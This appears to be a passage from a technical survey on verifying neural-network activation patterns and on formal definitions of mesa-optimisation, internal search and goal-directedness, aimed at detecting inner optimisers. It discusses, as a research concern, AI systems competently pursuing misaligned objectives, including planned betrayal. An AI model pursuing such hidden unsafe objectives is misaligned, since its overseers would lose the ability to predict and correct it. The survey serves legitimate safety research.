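To find candidate patterns, Gopinath and colleagues ran one ACAS Xu network on 384,221 inputs and trained decision trees to predict the advisory from the on/off states in each layer. Each path through a tree gives one candidate. They then modified Reluplex to constrain hidden units and tried to prove that the candidates guarantee the predicted advisories. One candidate for "clear of conflict", in the fifth of six hidden layers, matched 109,417 of the inputs. They could prove only a stricter version, which constrained 48 of the layer's 50 units.

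The stricter pattern was useful as a lemma. To show that every input in some region leads to "clear of conflict", one can prove that every input in the region produces the pattern, and separately that the pattern forces the advisory. For one property the two proofs took 2 and 5 minutes, while Reluplex needed 31 minutes to prove the property directly. Learning the trees took another four and a half minutes for the whole network. For two harder properties no pattern covered the entire region, and the researchers divided the work among parallel jobs. A direct query for one of these properties had timed out after 12 hours. When the work was divided, the part that the pattern covered took an hour, and the longest of the remaining jobs took 2 hours 10 minutes. These times are not directly comparable with the 12-hour query, but the first property's 7 minutes against 31 is fairly good evidence that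 facts about activations can help to prove facts about outputs.

Two images of the same handwritten digit differ by much more than the width of the box that a robustness proof usually covers. Even if a verifier certified the box around every training image, new images would fall outside all of them. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) therefore tries to specify a digit by the activations it produces. For each digit, the specification requires every unit whose state was the same for at least 99% of the training images of that digit to be in that state.

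For the digit 1, on a network with four layers of 256 units, the verifier Marabou proved that the network labels every input that matches this pattern as a 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. When Geng and colleagues required the training images to agree completely, fewer units qualified, so the pattern became looser and covered 1,124 of the test images, but it lost the guarantee. Even among inputs close to one particular image, Marabou could exclude only two of the nine wrong labels.

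They also proved that no input can match the 99% patterns of two different digits. This is strictly a proposition about activations, since it doesn't involve the output.

The 99% rule includes many units that the proof doesn't need. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removes units one at a time, runs Marabou after each removal, and restores the unit if the proof fails or takes longer than five minutes. For the digit 0, this reduced the pattern from 751 units to 480 and raised its coverage of the test images from 71.5% to 98.8%, but took 751 calls to Marabou. A variant that removes random groups of units needed only 33 calls and ended with 532 units and 93% coverage.

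Removing units from a pattern makes each proof harder because it leaves more ReLUs for the verifier to split on. Even with the remaining units fixed, the method doesn't scale far. Geng and colleagues could estimate patterns covering 8,192 units in VGG-19, a large image classifier, but considered it impossible to verify them with current tools.

More recent work allows numerical limits as well as on/off states. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) automates the decision-tree method and lets a rule require, for instance, that one unit be at most 5.02 and another at least 0.7. This makes rules more flexible, but they again depend on scale. *BernBRS* (2026) also restricts hidden values to intervals, and uses these intervals to work backwards from a set of outputs. It computes a set of inputs that are guaranteed to produce outputs in that set, and a larger set that contains every input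 that does.

One of the on/off rules in *Prophecy*, for images that the network correctly labels as a 2, was right about every training image it matched but only 94.66% of the test images. A formal proof would remove this doubt about the network's label, though not about whether the label is correct. However, when the tool can't prove a rule for the whole region, it narrows the region and tries again, first by fixing the layer's activations to those of a single example and finally by fixing the input too. The last attempt always succeeds, because running the network on one input is enough to check it. A "proved" rule may therefore cover a large part of the input space or only a single image.

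A more basic limitation is that all these patterns come from the network they are supposed to specify. Geng and colleagues suggest that their pattern for the digit 1 could serve as a machine-checkable definition of a 1. The pattern seems closer to a definition of what this network classifies as a 1. If the network had learned to rely on an irrelevant mark in the corner of the image, the pattern would probably include units that respond to the mark, and the proof could still succeed.

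On/off states also depend on how the network is built, in ways that have nothing to do with scale. When x1 and x2 are between −1 and 1,

ReLU(x1 + x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2) − 2 + ReLU(−x1 − x2).

We can therefore replace h1 with two units and a constant without changing the output. One of the new units is off only at a single corner of the input range, and the other is on exactly when x1 + x2 is negative, which is when h1 was off. Whether this changes the algorithm is harder to tell than for rescaling a unit, which clearly doesn't change it, or replacing merge sort with selection sort, which clearly does. Without a criterion for when a network implements an algorithm, we have no principled way to decide which rewritings should leave a specification true.

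### Interventions and decompositions

Suppose someone had such a criterion and used it to identify five hidden units as the scores of five candidate plans, and the output as the number of the chosen plan. Checking that the network always chooses the plan with the highest score would then be an ordinary VNN-LIB query. One counterexample would be an input for which the network outputs plan 3 even though plan 1 has a higher score, and a short list of "or" clauses would cover all such combinations. The query would be easy to write, but whether a verifier could finish the proof would depend on the size of the network.

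Claims about interventions are harder to express in VNN-LIB. To find out whether a unit influences the output, researchers often use an intervention, setting the unit's activation to a chosen value and observing what changes downstream. In the two-unit network, the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 gives h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and y = 2. If we set h2 to 0 and leave h1 alone, y drops to 1. A VNN-LIB query can't do this directly, because its assertions only select among runs the network can produce, and this run isn't one of them. If we fix the same input and assert that H[1] equals 0, the verifier returns "unsat", because h2 is 1 at that input. If we leave the input free, the verifier finds inputs where h2 is 0 anyway, all of which have x1 no greater than x2.

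The usual remedy is to build the intervention into a modified network and then run the verifier on that network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks provable guarantees about circuits, which are subsets of a network's components thought to account for some behaviour. It also defines the verification problem only in terms of inputs and outputs.

The language also cannot quantify over decompositions of the network, meaning the ways of dividing it into parts with different roles. Each hidden variable has to name a particular value in the model. A query can therefore help to check the claim that units 12 to 16 hold the scores of the plans, but not the claim that some group of units holds them. Submitting a separate query for every group is possible in principle but impractical, because there are more than 10^18 ways to choose ten units from the 300 in an ACAS Xu network. The scores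 might also be weighted sums of many activations rather than the values of individual units, and there are infinitely many such sums.

This matters much less for proving that a network runs a search than for proving that it doesn't. One suitable decomposition is enough to prove that it does, however people found it, so they can guess one from experiments and use the verifier only to check it. To prove that the network doesn't run a search, they have to rule out every decomposition that the definition allows.

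## Optimisation defined as internal search

The number of decompositions someone would have to rule out depends on what counts as a search. Hubinger and colleagues require an optimiser to be "internally searching through a search space" for candidates that do well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The candidates can be possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies "or similar". Definitions have not become much more formal since. For example, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a mesa-optimiser as a model that searches for a good answer instead of memorising one for each situation.

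### What a specification would have to contain

A specification based on this definition needs four parts:

- a set of candidates, such as the legal moves in a chess position
- an objective u(x, c), which gives candidate c a score for the input x
- a selection rule that makes the output depend on the scores, for example by choosing the candidate with the highest one
- a claim that the candidates, the scores and the selection are all present inside the system

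Without its claim about internal computation, the definition would apply to every function. For any function f, we can let the candidates be its possible outputs and define u(x, c) as 1 if c = f(x) and 0 otherwise. The output then always has the highest score, so f "selects" the best candidate. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about bricks and bottle caps. They distinguish the mesa-objective, which the system uses in its own search, from the behavioural objective, which an ideal observer would infer from the system's behaviour. A bottle cap has the behavioural objective of acting like a bottle cap and always achieves it, but knowing this isn't useful.

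They also had a hunch that, given a very unfamiliar input, a system that selects by score will still choose something that scores well, whereas a system without a search is more likely to stop working. One of them explained this argument, with fairly low confidence, in the discussion under *Selection vs Control*, the researcher Abram Demski's response to the paper. The same author conceded that behaviour does the damage, and that they would have liked a purely behavioural definition but had not found one that worked. Internal search is therefore a proxy for what worries them, the competent pursuit of a coherent but unsafe objective. According to a footnote in the paper, it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

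### Hard cases

The bottle cap is the easiest case. Daniel Filan used it in "Bottle Caps Aren't Optimizers" to argue against definitions of optimisation based on a system's effects. As he recalls in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, these definitions count a system as optimising for a goal if the goal would be achieved less well without the system. The cap meets that test, but it has no candidates to search over, because nothing in it represents an alternative to what it does.

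It is less clear whether a thermostat performs search. *Searching for Searching for Search*, a post on how to recognise search in neural networks, points out that we could describe a thermostat as searching over the options "up" and "down". Suppose it subtracts the room's temperature from the target and turns the heating up if the result is positive. We can call the result the score of "up" and its negative the score of "down", so that the thermostat picks the option with the higher score. We can also describe the same mechanism as checking the sign of a single number.

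A table that stores a perfect move for every chess position is not an optimiser under this definition, but a program that searches for the same moves is. A second table is harder to classify. It stores a score for every legal move in every position, and the player picks the move with the highest score. This system has candidates, scores and a selection rule, but it does hardly more computation than the first table. Whether it counts as an optimiser depends on whether searching requires working out the scores or only reading them. Reading them seems too little, but excluding every system that uses stored scores would be too strict, because chess programs that clearly search often save evaluations for reuse.

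Real systems can mix the two approaches, since memory can replace computation. Hubinger and colleagues expect that penalising a model's length will favour mesa-optimisers, and that penalising its running time will favour heuristics worked out in advance. They conjecture that the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of AND, OR and NOT gates) that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimiser. Nobody can prove or refute this until "mesa-optimiser" has a definition that applies to circuits.

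*Learning through Internalization* (2026) formally defines what it means for a model to take over the work of a slower process. In the approximate version of the definition, the new model's average loss must be within ε of the slower process's, and the new model must be faster on every input. The definition compares only results and speed, so if the slower process was a search, the new model might run a shorter search or none at all.

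A language model's last step looks more like a search than either chess table does. The model scores every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and in the simplest setting the program running it outputs the highest-scoring one. The candidates, scores and selection rule are all easy to find. If these are enough to make a system an optimiser, every language model is one by construction, and so are the ordinary image classifiers that the definition is meant to exclude. *Clarifying mesa optimization* says that even a transformer's attention layers, which scan many inputs and reweight them, might technically meet the definition, but considers this an unhelpful way to think about transformers.

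It is surprisingly hard to exclude the choice of a token without excluding too much:

- We could require the system to apply the same scoring procedure to every candidate. But the score of token t is typically w_t · h, where h is the list of activations in the last layer and w_t is a list of weights for that token. The procedure is the same for every token.
- We could require later candidates to depend on earlier scores. That excludes token choice, but also a program that scores every option and outputs the best, which Demski treats as the extreme case of selection with cheap evaluation.
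- We could require the scores to reflect predicted consequences, such as where a plan would lead. This excludes both the classifier and the token choice, and seems closest to the original worry. But it turns a definition of "optimiser" into a definition of "planner".

The token example also makes it unclear what "inside the system" means, because the final choice usually happens in ordinary code outside the network. A similar problem arises when a model writes out three plans, compares them and picks one. "Clarifying mesa optimization" says it is very likely that transformers can't run a search of variable length, such as a tree search, but that a model could do fairly complicated reasoning by generating text step by step. The search would then be spread over many runs of the network, and a specification about a single run would not cover it.

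Least squares shows that an optimiser may not need to try anything. Suppose we want the number w for which w·x best predicts y, given the points (1, 2) and (2, 3). The objective is to minimise the squared error, (w − 2)² + (2w − 3)². A closed formula gives the answer directly:

w = (1·2 + 2·3)/(1² + 2²) = 1.6.

Gradient descent starts with a guess and repeatedly moves it against the slope of the error, which here is 10w − 16. With a step size of 0.05 and a first guess of 0, the next guesses are 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and so on, each halving the distance to 1.6. Gradient descent, like other training algorithms, counts as an optimiser under the 2019 definition. The formula does not seem to qualify, because it gives the answer directly without testing other values.

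But if we raise the step size to 0.1, the first update is w − 0.1(10w − 16), which equals 1.6 whatever w was, so the search reduces to the formula. It is also unclear whether gradient descent represents its objective explicitly, since it computes only the slope and never the error itself. *Three questions about mesa optimizers* describes a network that finds the best input to a given function, either by trying many values or by taking the derivative and using Newton's method, and treats both as search or optimisation of some sort. On a squared error like this one, Newton's method also finishes in one step. A commenter on "Selection vs Control" goes further and counts a program as an optimiser if it differentiates a function and solves for the point where the slope is zero. This broader view seems right for safety purposes, because a system that could solve directly for the plan that best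 served a bad objective would be at least as worrying as one that had to try thousands of plans.

The last case is a chess program that evaluates fewer and fewer moves. At first it evaluates 30 in each position, then a learned heuristic narrows these to three, and eventually to one. With only one candidate, the score can't affect the choice, so we could delete the evaluation without changing any move. The program no longer selects between moves, even if a great deal of search produced the heuristic. "Clarifying mesa optimization" compares this to a grandmaster with one second to move, whose choice approximates what longer thought would have produced. According to the post, networks probably work in a similar way, with heuristics that skip or approximate steps of a search, so there is probably no sharp point at which a model starts to optimise.

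To distinguish a program that searches from one that relies wholly on its heuristic, we have to ask what it would have done if a move's score had been different. Counting the candidates in a typical run isn't enough. Suppose a program accepts its first idea unless the score falls below a threshold, which happens in one position out of a hundred. It usually considers only one move, as the heuristic program does. But the score matters in every position, because a low enough score would have made the program look for another move.

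### Selection and control

Demski argues that "optimisation" refers to two different things, and that the 2019 definition covers only one of them. A selection process can try any candidate, gets feedback on how good each one is, and is committed only to its final choice. A control process has to act as it goes and can't undo its actions. The standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which follows a single path and uses its sensors to correct its course. *Control vs Selection* contrasts it with a device that can repeatedly teleport you to any point in space and back until you find the target.

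Thermostats and plants are controllers without an internal search. A guided missile may have a model of the target's movement and an explicit objective, but it isn't an optimiser under the 2019 definition if it computes its steering from a formula. A chess program is both a controller and an optimiser, because its moves in a real game are final but it chooses each one by evaluating many that it never plays.

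This matters because a controller could also pursue the wrong objective. Demski thinks this might cause severe misalignment, though not a betrayal that the system had explicitly planned. He adds in the discussion that a controller like the missile might be simple enough for training to find. Limiting computation to remove mesa-optimisers might not remove such a controller, he says, because it uses little computation for search. The 2019 author replied that difficult tasks probably do require search. A missile that had to choose its own target and evade countermeasures would be hard to steer by formulas alone. But the author acknowledged in the same reply that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, did well without any explicit search built into their architecture.

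Demski has no precise definition of the distinction between selection and control, and finds problems with each candidate he examines. Perfect feedback doesn't separate them, because gradient descent often has noisy feedback and a thermostat could have perfect readings. Whether one choice affects the value of later ones doesn't separate them either. A gambler who picks among slot machines with fixed odds faces the same options every time, but Demski still regards this as control because every pull costs money. His closest candidate is that only the final result matters in selection, while every outcome along the way matters in control. But he considers natural selection a clear case of selection, and it works on live organisms whose outcomes all count. A commenter replied that natural selection is a poor example of selection, since it makes only local changes and each organism's success depends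 on the ones that came before.

Demski himself raises the objection that matters most for verification, which is that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. The 2019 author agreed with this treatment, and matched the mesa-objective to the selection view and the behavioural objective to the control view. If that's right, the claim "this network selects among candidates" may be neither true nor false until someone chooses how to analyse the network.

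### Attempts to make the definition formal

"Searching for Searching for Search" tries to define search broadly enough to cover every variety. On its definition, a search uses its input or background assumptions to generate sets of options, which may be actions, outcomes or points in between, then uses those sets to generate new ones until it ends with a single action. The post lists ten operations that can occur along the way, including evaluating, comparing, merging and eliminating options. It concludes that the definition is far too broad to be useful in practice. An ordinary feed-forward network arguably meets it, if we treat each layer's activations as a set of options and the output as an action. The post suggests looking instead for individual operations, such as evaluation, which are easier to define and so would be easier to detect. But detecting evaluation would not be enough to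 show that a network is searching, because an image classifier also evaluates labels.

Narrower definitions risk missing real searches. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) count finding one solution among 2^N candidates as N bits of optimisation, and ask where those bits come from. Some may come from searching over constraints instead of solutions. A chess player who notices a threat to the queen can discard every plan that ignores it, without imagining any of those plans. The candidates inside a network might likewise be threats, groups of moves or solutions to an easier problem. The form of the objective is also uncertain. In Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method for playing games, the objective is a function that evaluates positions. In the route-finding algorithm A*, it is a location, and an estimate of the distance to it guides the search.

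*Agents over cartesian world models* is much more exact about objectives. It describes an agent and its environment with four sets (actions, observations, environmental states and the agent's internal states) and functions that update them. It then classifies agents by what their utility functions depend on. A paperclip maximiser's utility depends on the state of the environment, while a "twitch-bot"'s depends only on its own twitching. The paper also describes two agents that behave identically but decide differently, because one picks the best action and the other picks the best rule for turning internal states into actions. But the framework assumes that the agent maximises an explicit utility function, and it contains no test for whether a given network does so.

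Other researchers hope to prove that certain behaviour requires search. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes a past prize for a theorem showing that a system which steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably has an internal world model and a search process. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* sketches a way to state such a theorem. It considers only policies that perform well across a wide range of environments and have short descriptions. The limit on length excludes lookup tables, which need a row for every possible sequence of observations. The theorem would then give a minimum "degree of agent structure" for the remaining policies. The post acknowledges that this is not yet a conjecture, because most of the central terms, including that degree, are undefined.

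Researchers have had more success with world models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that can generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that strong average performance under uncertainty requires world models and a memory that resembles beliefs. But an agent can have a world model without searching, as the guided missile shows. Richens and colleagues also extract the model from the agent's policy, which is what it does in each situation. A lookup table with the same policy would yield the same model, so having a world model in this sense is an input-output property.

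Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, proposes a formal measure for detecting mesa-optimisers. The paper defines an ideal agent as one that balances curiosity (reducing its prediction errors) with empowerment (having many actions with predictable results). It measures how far a system is from that ideal by comparing the reward functions that would produce each one's behaviour. The chess table and the chess program should therefore get the same score, although the 2019 definition distinguishes between them. Kapelko admits that this account of agency rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

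### What could be specified now

People who study particular networks get by with a simpler definition. For Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a search is an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best according to an evaluation criterion. We can write most of this as a specification if someone has already proposed which activations hold the candidates c_1(x), …, c_k(x) and their scores s_1(x), …, s_k(x), and what the objective u is. For every input x in a set X, two statements must hold:

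- |s_i(x) − u(x, c_i(x))| ≤ ε for every candidate i
- if s_i(x) is the highest score, the output is c_i(x)

VNN-LIB 2.0 can already express the statement about the output. It can express the statement about the scores too, if u is simple arithmetic, such as the length of a path through a maze. We can also require the candidates to differ, so that k copies of one plan don't count as k plans.

The choice of a token passes this test with zero error, using w_t · h as the objective. But we read this objective off the network, and if that were allowed, almost any set of numbers could count as scores for something. The specification is more informative if u comes from outside the network and is much simpler than it, as "number of steps to the exit" is, though how much simpler u should be is a matter of judgement.

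It is also unclear how explicit the objective must be. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) studies a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and presents it as an agentic mesa-optimiser. The paper sets aside transformers that fit a linear regression to the examples in their input, because it doesn't consider this agentic behaviour. But it finds that the Sokoban network's preference for shorter paths is implicit in how its planning unfolds. If no activation holds a score for path length, the network would fail the specification above when u is path length.

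The number of candidates is easier to handle because we can state it in the claim. "On every maze in X, the network scores at least five different paths by length and outputs the shortest" is true or false regardless of whether scoring five paths makes the network an optimiser. This works for proving that the network runs a particular search, but to prove that it runs none, someone has to fix the smallest k, the largest ε, the permitted objectives and the permitted ways of reading candidates from activations. If these limits are too loose, even a harmless classifier will count as a search, and if they are too strict, a network could pass while solving directly for the best way to achieve a bad objective.

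## Optimisation defined by its effects

If the worry is that a system will competently pursue a bad objective, it may not matter whether it does so by searching. Several definitions are therefore based on what a system brings about, regardless of how it works. They apply whether or not reading stored scores counts as a search, but they must distinguish a system that pursues a goal from one that merely ends up somewhere. Good test cases for this distinction are a ball that rolls into a valley, the thermostat, and the table that stores a perfect move for every chess position.

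### Hitting a small target

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures how unlikely it is that a random choice would have done as well as the system did. The measure needs a set of possible outcomes and a ranking of them from best to worst:

optimisation power = −log₂(number of outcomes at least as good as the one reached / number of possible outcomes).

If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the system reaches the fourth best, the share is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and the power is 8 bits. Halving the share adds one bit.

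Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system takes no action or some standard one. The choice of default can change the result. Suppose a landscape is divided into 1,024 cells, lower cells are better, and a ball comes to rest in one of the four lowest. If every cell is equally likely by default, the ball has −log₂(4/1,024) = 8 bits of optimisation power. If the default includes gravity, the ball was certain to end up there, so it has −log₂(1) = 0 bits.

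A commenter on "Towards Measures of Optimisation" argues that finding the right default is the whole problem, because it requires knowing which outcomes are easy to reach. The commenter imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first counts as far more bits of optimisation, although both are equally easy to press. The post also looks for a measure that accounts for how much better one outcome is than another, but doesn't find a satisfactory one. One version changes when we multiply all the utilities by a constant, and another changes when we add a terrible outcome that never happens.

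Alex Flint's definition, from "The ground of optimization" (2020), is based on a system's whole path instead of a single result. An optimising system, as quoted in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations", and must do so from a broad set of starting states and despite perturbations.

For example, suppose a controller halves a system's distance from zero at each step, and then a disturbance pushes the system by up to 0.1 in either direction. A system that starts anywhere between −1 and 1 is within 0.6 of zero after one step, then within 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25 after the next three. It then stays within 0.25, because half of 0.25 plus 0.1 is 0.225. The target range, from −0.25 to 0.25, is a quarter as wide as the starting range, so reaching it represents 2 bits of optimisation power if every starting state is an equally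 likely outcome by default.

The ball in the valley also meets Flint's definition, since it returns to the bottom after a push, and so does a thermostat together with its heater and room. Kenton and colleagues object that the definition doesn't determine which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. If friction alone halved the distance to zero, a controller that did nothing would get the same result. Flint also suggests asking whether the system can be redirected to another target, but Kenton and colleagues reply that intervening on almost any part of a system changes where it ends up.

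We could instead remove the controller and see whether the system still reaches the target. In the example it doesn't, because nothing else moves the system towards zero. But a bottle cap would also pass this test, since water would leak out of the bottle without it.

### Explaining behaviour by a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a sequence of actions. On one, the system is a device, which maps what it observes to actions by some fixed rule. On the other, it is an agent, which picks actions that serve some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule

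P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the weighted average of the probability of the observed actions over all the goals considered. M_d is the same average over devices.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The balloons were the possible goals, and a device was a rule that chose the triangle's direction from its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, −ln M_g was 11.31 and −ln M_d was 18.16. The path was therefore about 940 (e^6.85) times more likely under the agent explanation than under the device explanation, and the probability that the triangle was an agent was 99.9%. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 200 million times more likely under the device explanation. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon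 36 steps away was still classified as an agent.

The result can depend on which goals we allow. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. With a single fixed goal, the agent explanation did much worse than the device explanation (92.1 against 64.5 on the same scale, where lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change, the agent explanation's score fell to 30.3, which was better than the device explanation's.

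Orseau and colleagues describe the thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. A falling stone is a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that can play well without any tree search. Describing this network as a device takes a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while describing it as an agent only requires stating its goal, which is to win. They conclude that even a purely reactive system can be much better described as an agent than as a device. By the same reasoning, the chess table would be an agent, because writing it out would take far longer than stating its goal.

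Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, gives a degree instead of a probability. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define it as how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it optimises a utility function U than by guessing at random. For this they need a model of what someone optimising U would do, including someone who does it badly. For each level of expected utility that is possible, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as it can be otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The score of a policy π is

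MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ],

where π′ ranges over those maximally random policies, D over the decisions, Pa_D is the information available at decision D, and n_D is the number of options.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, each half the time, and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The model that predicts the mouse best also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log-probability is 0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options. So does a mouse that always moves away from it, because MEG counts avoiding an outcome as just as goal-directed as seeking it.

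Multiplying U by a constant doesn't change the score, which avoids one of the problems with adding utilities to optimisation power. When nobody knows the goal, the score is the maximum over a class of utility functions.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. As the policies they measured went from taking random actions 10% of the time to 90%, MEG fell from 2.4 to 0.008 for the actual reward, and from 26.1 to 0.09 for the best-fitting utility function that a small neural network could learn.

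In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the optimal policy each time. MEG for the actual reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. They explain the overall fall on the grounds that success at an easier task is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. For the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to pursue a narrower goal. With one square, this score was 34.3, below the 37.8 for the actual reward, although the network should have been able to learn a function close to that reward. The paper acknowledges that the algorithm guarantees only a lower bound.

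MEG compares a goal-based explanation of behaviour with random behaviour, but not with a mechanical explanation. A ball that always rolls downhill gets the maximum score of 0.69 if we treat its direction as a decision and its height as the variable its goal depends on. Orseau and colleagues' method can favour the mechanical explanation, and Yudkowsky also requires that there be no better description that leaves out optimisation.

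### Adapting when actions have different effects

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They argue that a definition based only on what a system actually does could wrongly count a rock as an agent if it happened to be the optimal size to block a pipe. Their definition excludes the rock because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

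Their main example also has a mouse and cheese. The mouse chooses to go left or right on ice, and ends up where it intended with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75·0.9 + 0.25·0.1 = 0.70,

against 0.30 if it chooses left. If we change q to 0.1, these numbers swap, and a mouse that knows about the change should go left. If it doesn't know, it will go right anyway, so the test needs a way to inform the system, such as repeated trials.

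Kenton and colleagues formalise this by distinguishing ordinary variables, like the mouse's position, from mechanisms, which determine how each variable depends on the others. Here the mechanisms are p, q and the mouse's decision rule. Their algorithm changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records which mechanisms respond. It identifies a choice as a decision if the rule behind it responds to changes in downstream mechanisms, but stops responding when the choice no longer has any effect. It identifies a variable as something the agent values for its own sake if the agent still responds to changes in that variable's mechanism after the variable's effects have been cut off. The mouse values the cheese for its own sake, but values its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

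"Discovering Agents" proves that the algorithm correctly finds all the decisions and goals under several assumptions, the strongest of which is that every agent plays optimally after every intervention. MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, point out that the same causal model contains an agent if p and q are labelled as mechanisms, but not if they are labelled as ordinary variables. The theory doesn't determine which label is right.

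Kenton and colleagues don't count an existing thermostat as an agent, because it would not adapt if someone rewired its heater to cool the room. They do count the thermostat together with its creation process, because its designers would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms. Likewise, they count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy, because it no longer changes. This makes the definition awkward to use for finding mesa-optimisers, since it counts the base optimiser as an agent but usually excludes the trained network.

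A frozen network can still adapt if its input describes its situation. The chess table can't respond to a change in the rules, and neither can a search program with the rules built in. If we make the rules an input, the program can adapt, but so can a much larger table with an entry for every position under every set of rules. The test therefore detects sensitivity to the relevant information, whether or not the system searches.

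A system's ability to adapt does imply something about what it has learned. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows how to recover a causal model of the environment from how an agent's policy changes under interventions. In one test, a simulated doctor adjusted treatment as the researchers changed how common certain hidden disease states were. The researchers could work out how those states were related from the doctor's choices alone. The reconstruction is exact for an optimal agent, and was still quite accurate when the agent made fairly large mistakes. But like the 2025 proof that Richens worked on, the method uses only the agent's policy and can't show how the agent chooses.

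The table below applies the five definitions to the three test cases. Orseau et al. and Kenton et al. discuss the thermostat themselves, and most of the other entries follow from the definitions.

| Definition | Ball in a valley | Thermostat | Chess table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power | 8 bits or 0, depending on the default | Depends on the default | Same as a program with the same moves |
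| Flint's definition | Optimising system | Optimising system, with heater and room | Optimising system, with board and a weaker opponent |
| Agent or device | Device | Borderline | Probably an agent |
| Adaptation | Not an agent | Not an agent, unless we include its designers | Not an agent, unless the rules are an input |
| MEG | High, if the goal is to be lower | High, if the goal is a set temperature | High, if the goal is to win |

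### Every behaviour maximises something

Every behaviour maximises some utility function, such as the one that assigns 1 to doing exactly what the system does and 0 to anything else. A stone lying in a field maximises the utility of lying in that field. So if every utility function is allowed, every system optimises something.

One answer is to penalise complicated goals. Suppose 30 coin tosses produce a random-looking string of heads and tails. Someone who decides afterwards that this string was the coin's goal can credit the coin with 30 bits of optimisation power. Yudkowsky replies that a goal has to shorten our description of events. Describing the goal "produce this exact string" takes about 30 bits, as many as describing the string itself, so positing the goal saves nothing. If the coin had landed heads every time, the goal "produce heads" would save most of the 30 bits, but "it always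 lands heads" is just as short and doesn't involve a goal.

Orseau and colleagues achieve something similar through the weights they give to goals. Their grid allowed only four goals, and in the most general version of their method, a goal's weight falls as its description gets longer. They note that the set of devices in this version includes every computer program, and a program can pursue a goal, so describing an agent as a device takes only a limited amount of extra length. Once we have observed enough behaviour, the agent explanation therefore gains no further advantage over the device explanation. To remedy this, they suggest penalising devices for computing time as well as length.

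MEG instead restricts what the goal can be about. A mouse that always goes left, regardless of where the cheese is, scores 0.69 if utility can depend on its own movements, because the goal "go left" predicts its behaviour perfectly. If utility can depend only on getting the cheese, the mouse scores 0, because no utility function predicts its behaviour better than a coin toss. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the class of utility functions is broad enough. We would therefore learn very little by measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. We would have to measure it towards something that the text affects, such as the user's opinions or the contents of a file. But we might then leave out a goal that the system does have. If the mouse goes left because the left wall is warm,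 for example, its score of 0 is misleading.

Kenton and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a change in behaviour. The rock won't respond to a wider pipe, whatever goal we invent for it. Flint's definition doesn't mention utility. It requires the system to reach a small target from many starting points. This excludes systems that drift, but the target can be as strange or unimportant as we like, so the ball qualifies.

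### Whether goal-directedness can be objective

With each of these answers, someone still has to choose a description language, a set of variables or a list of changes to try. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

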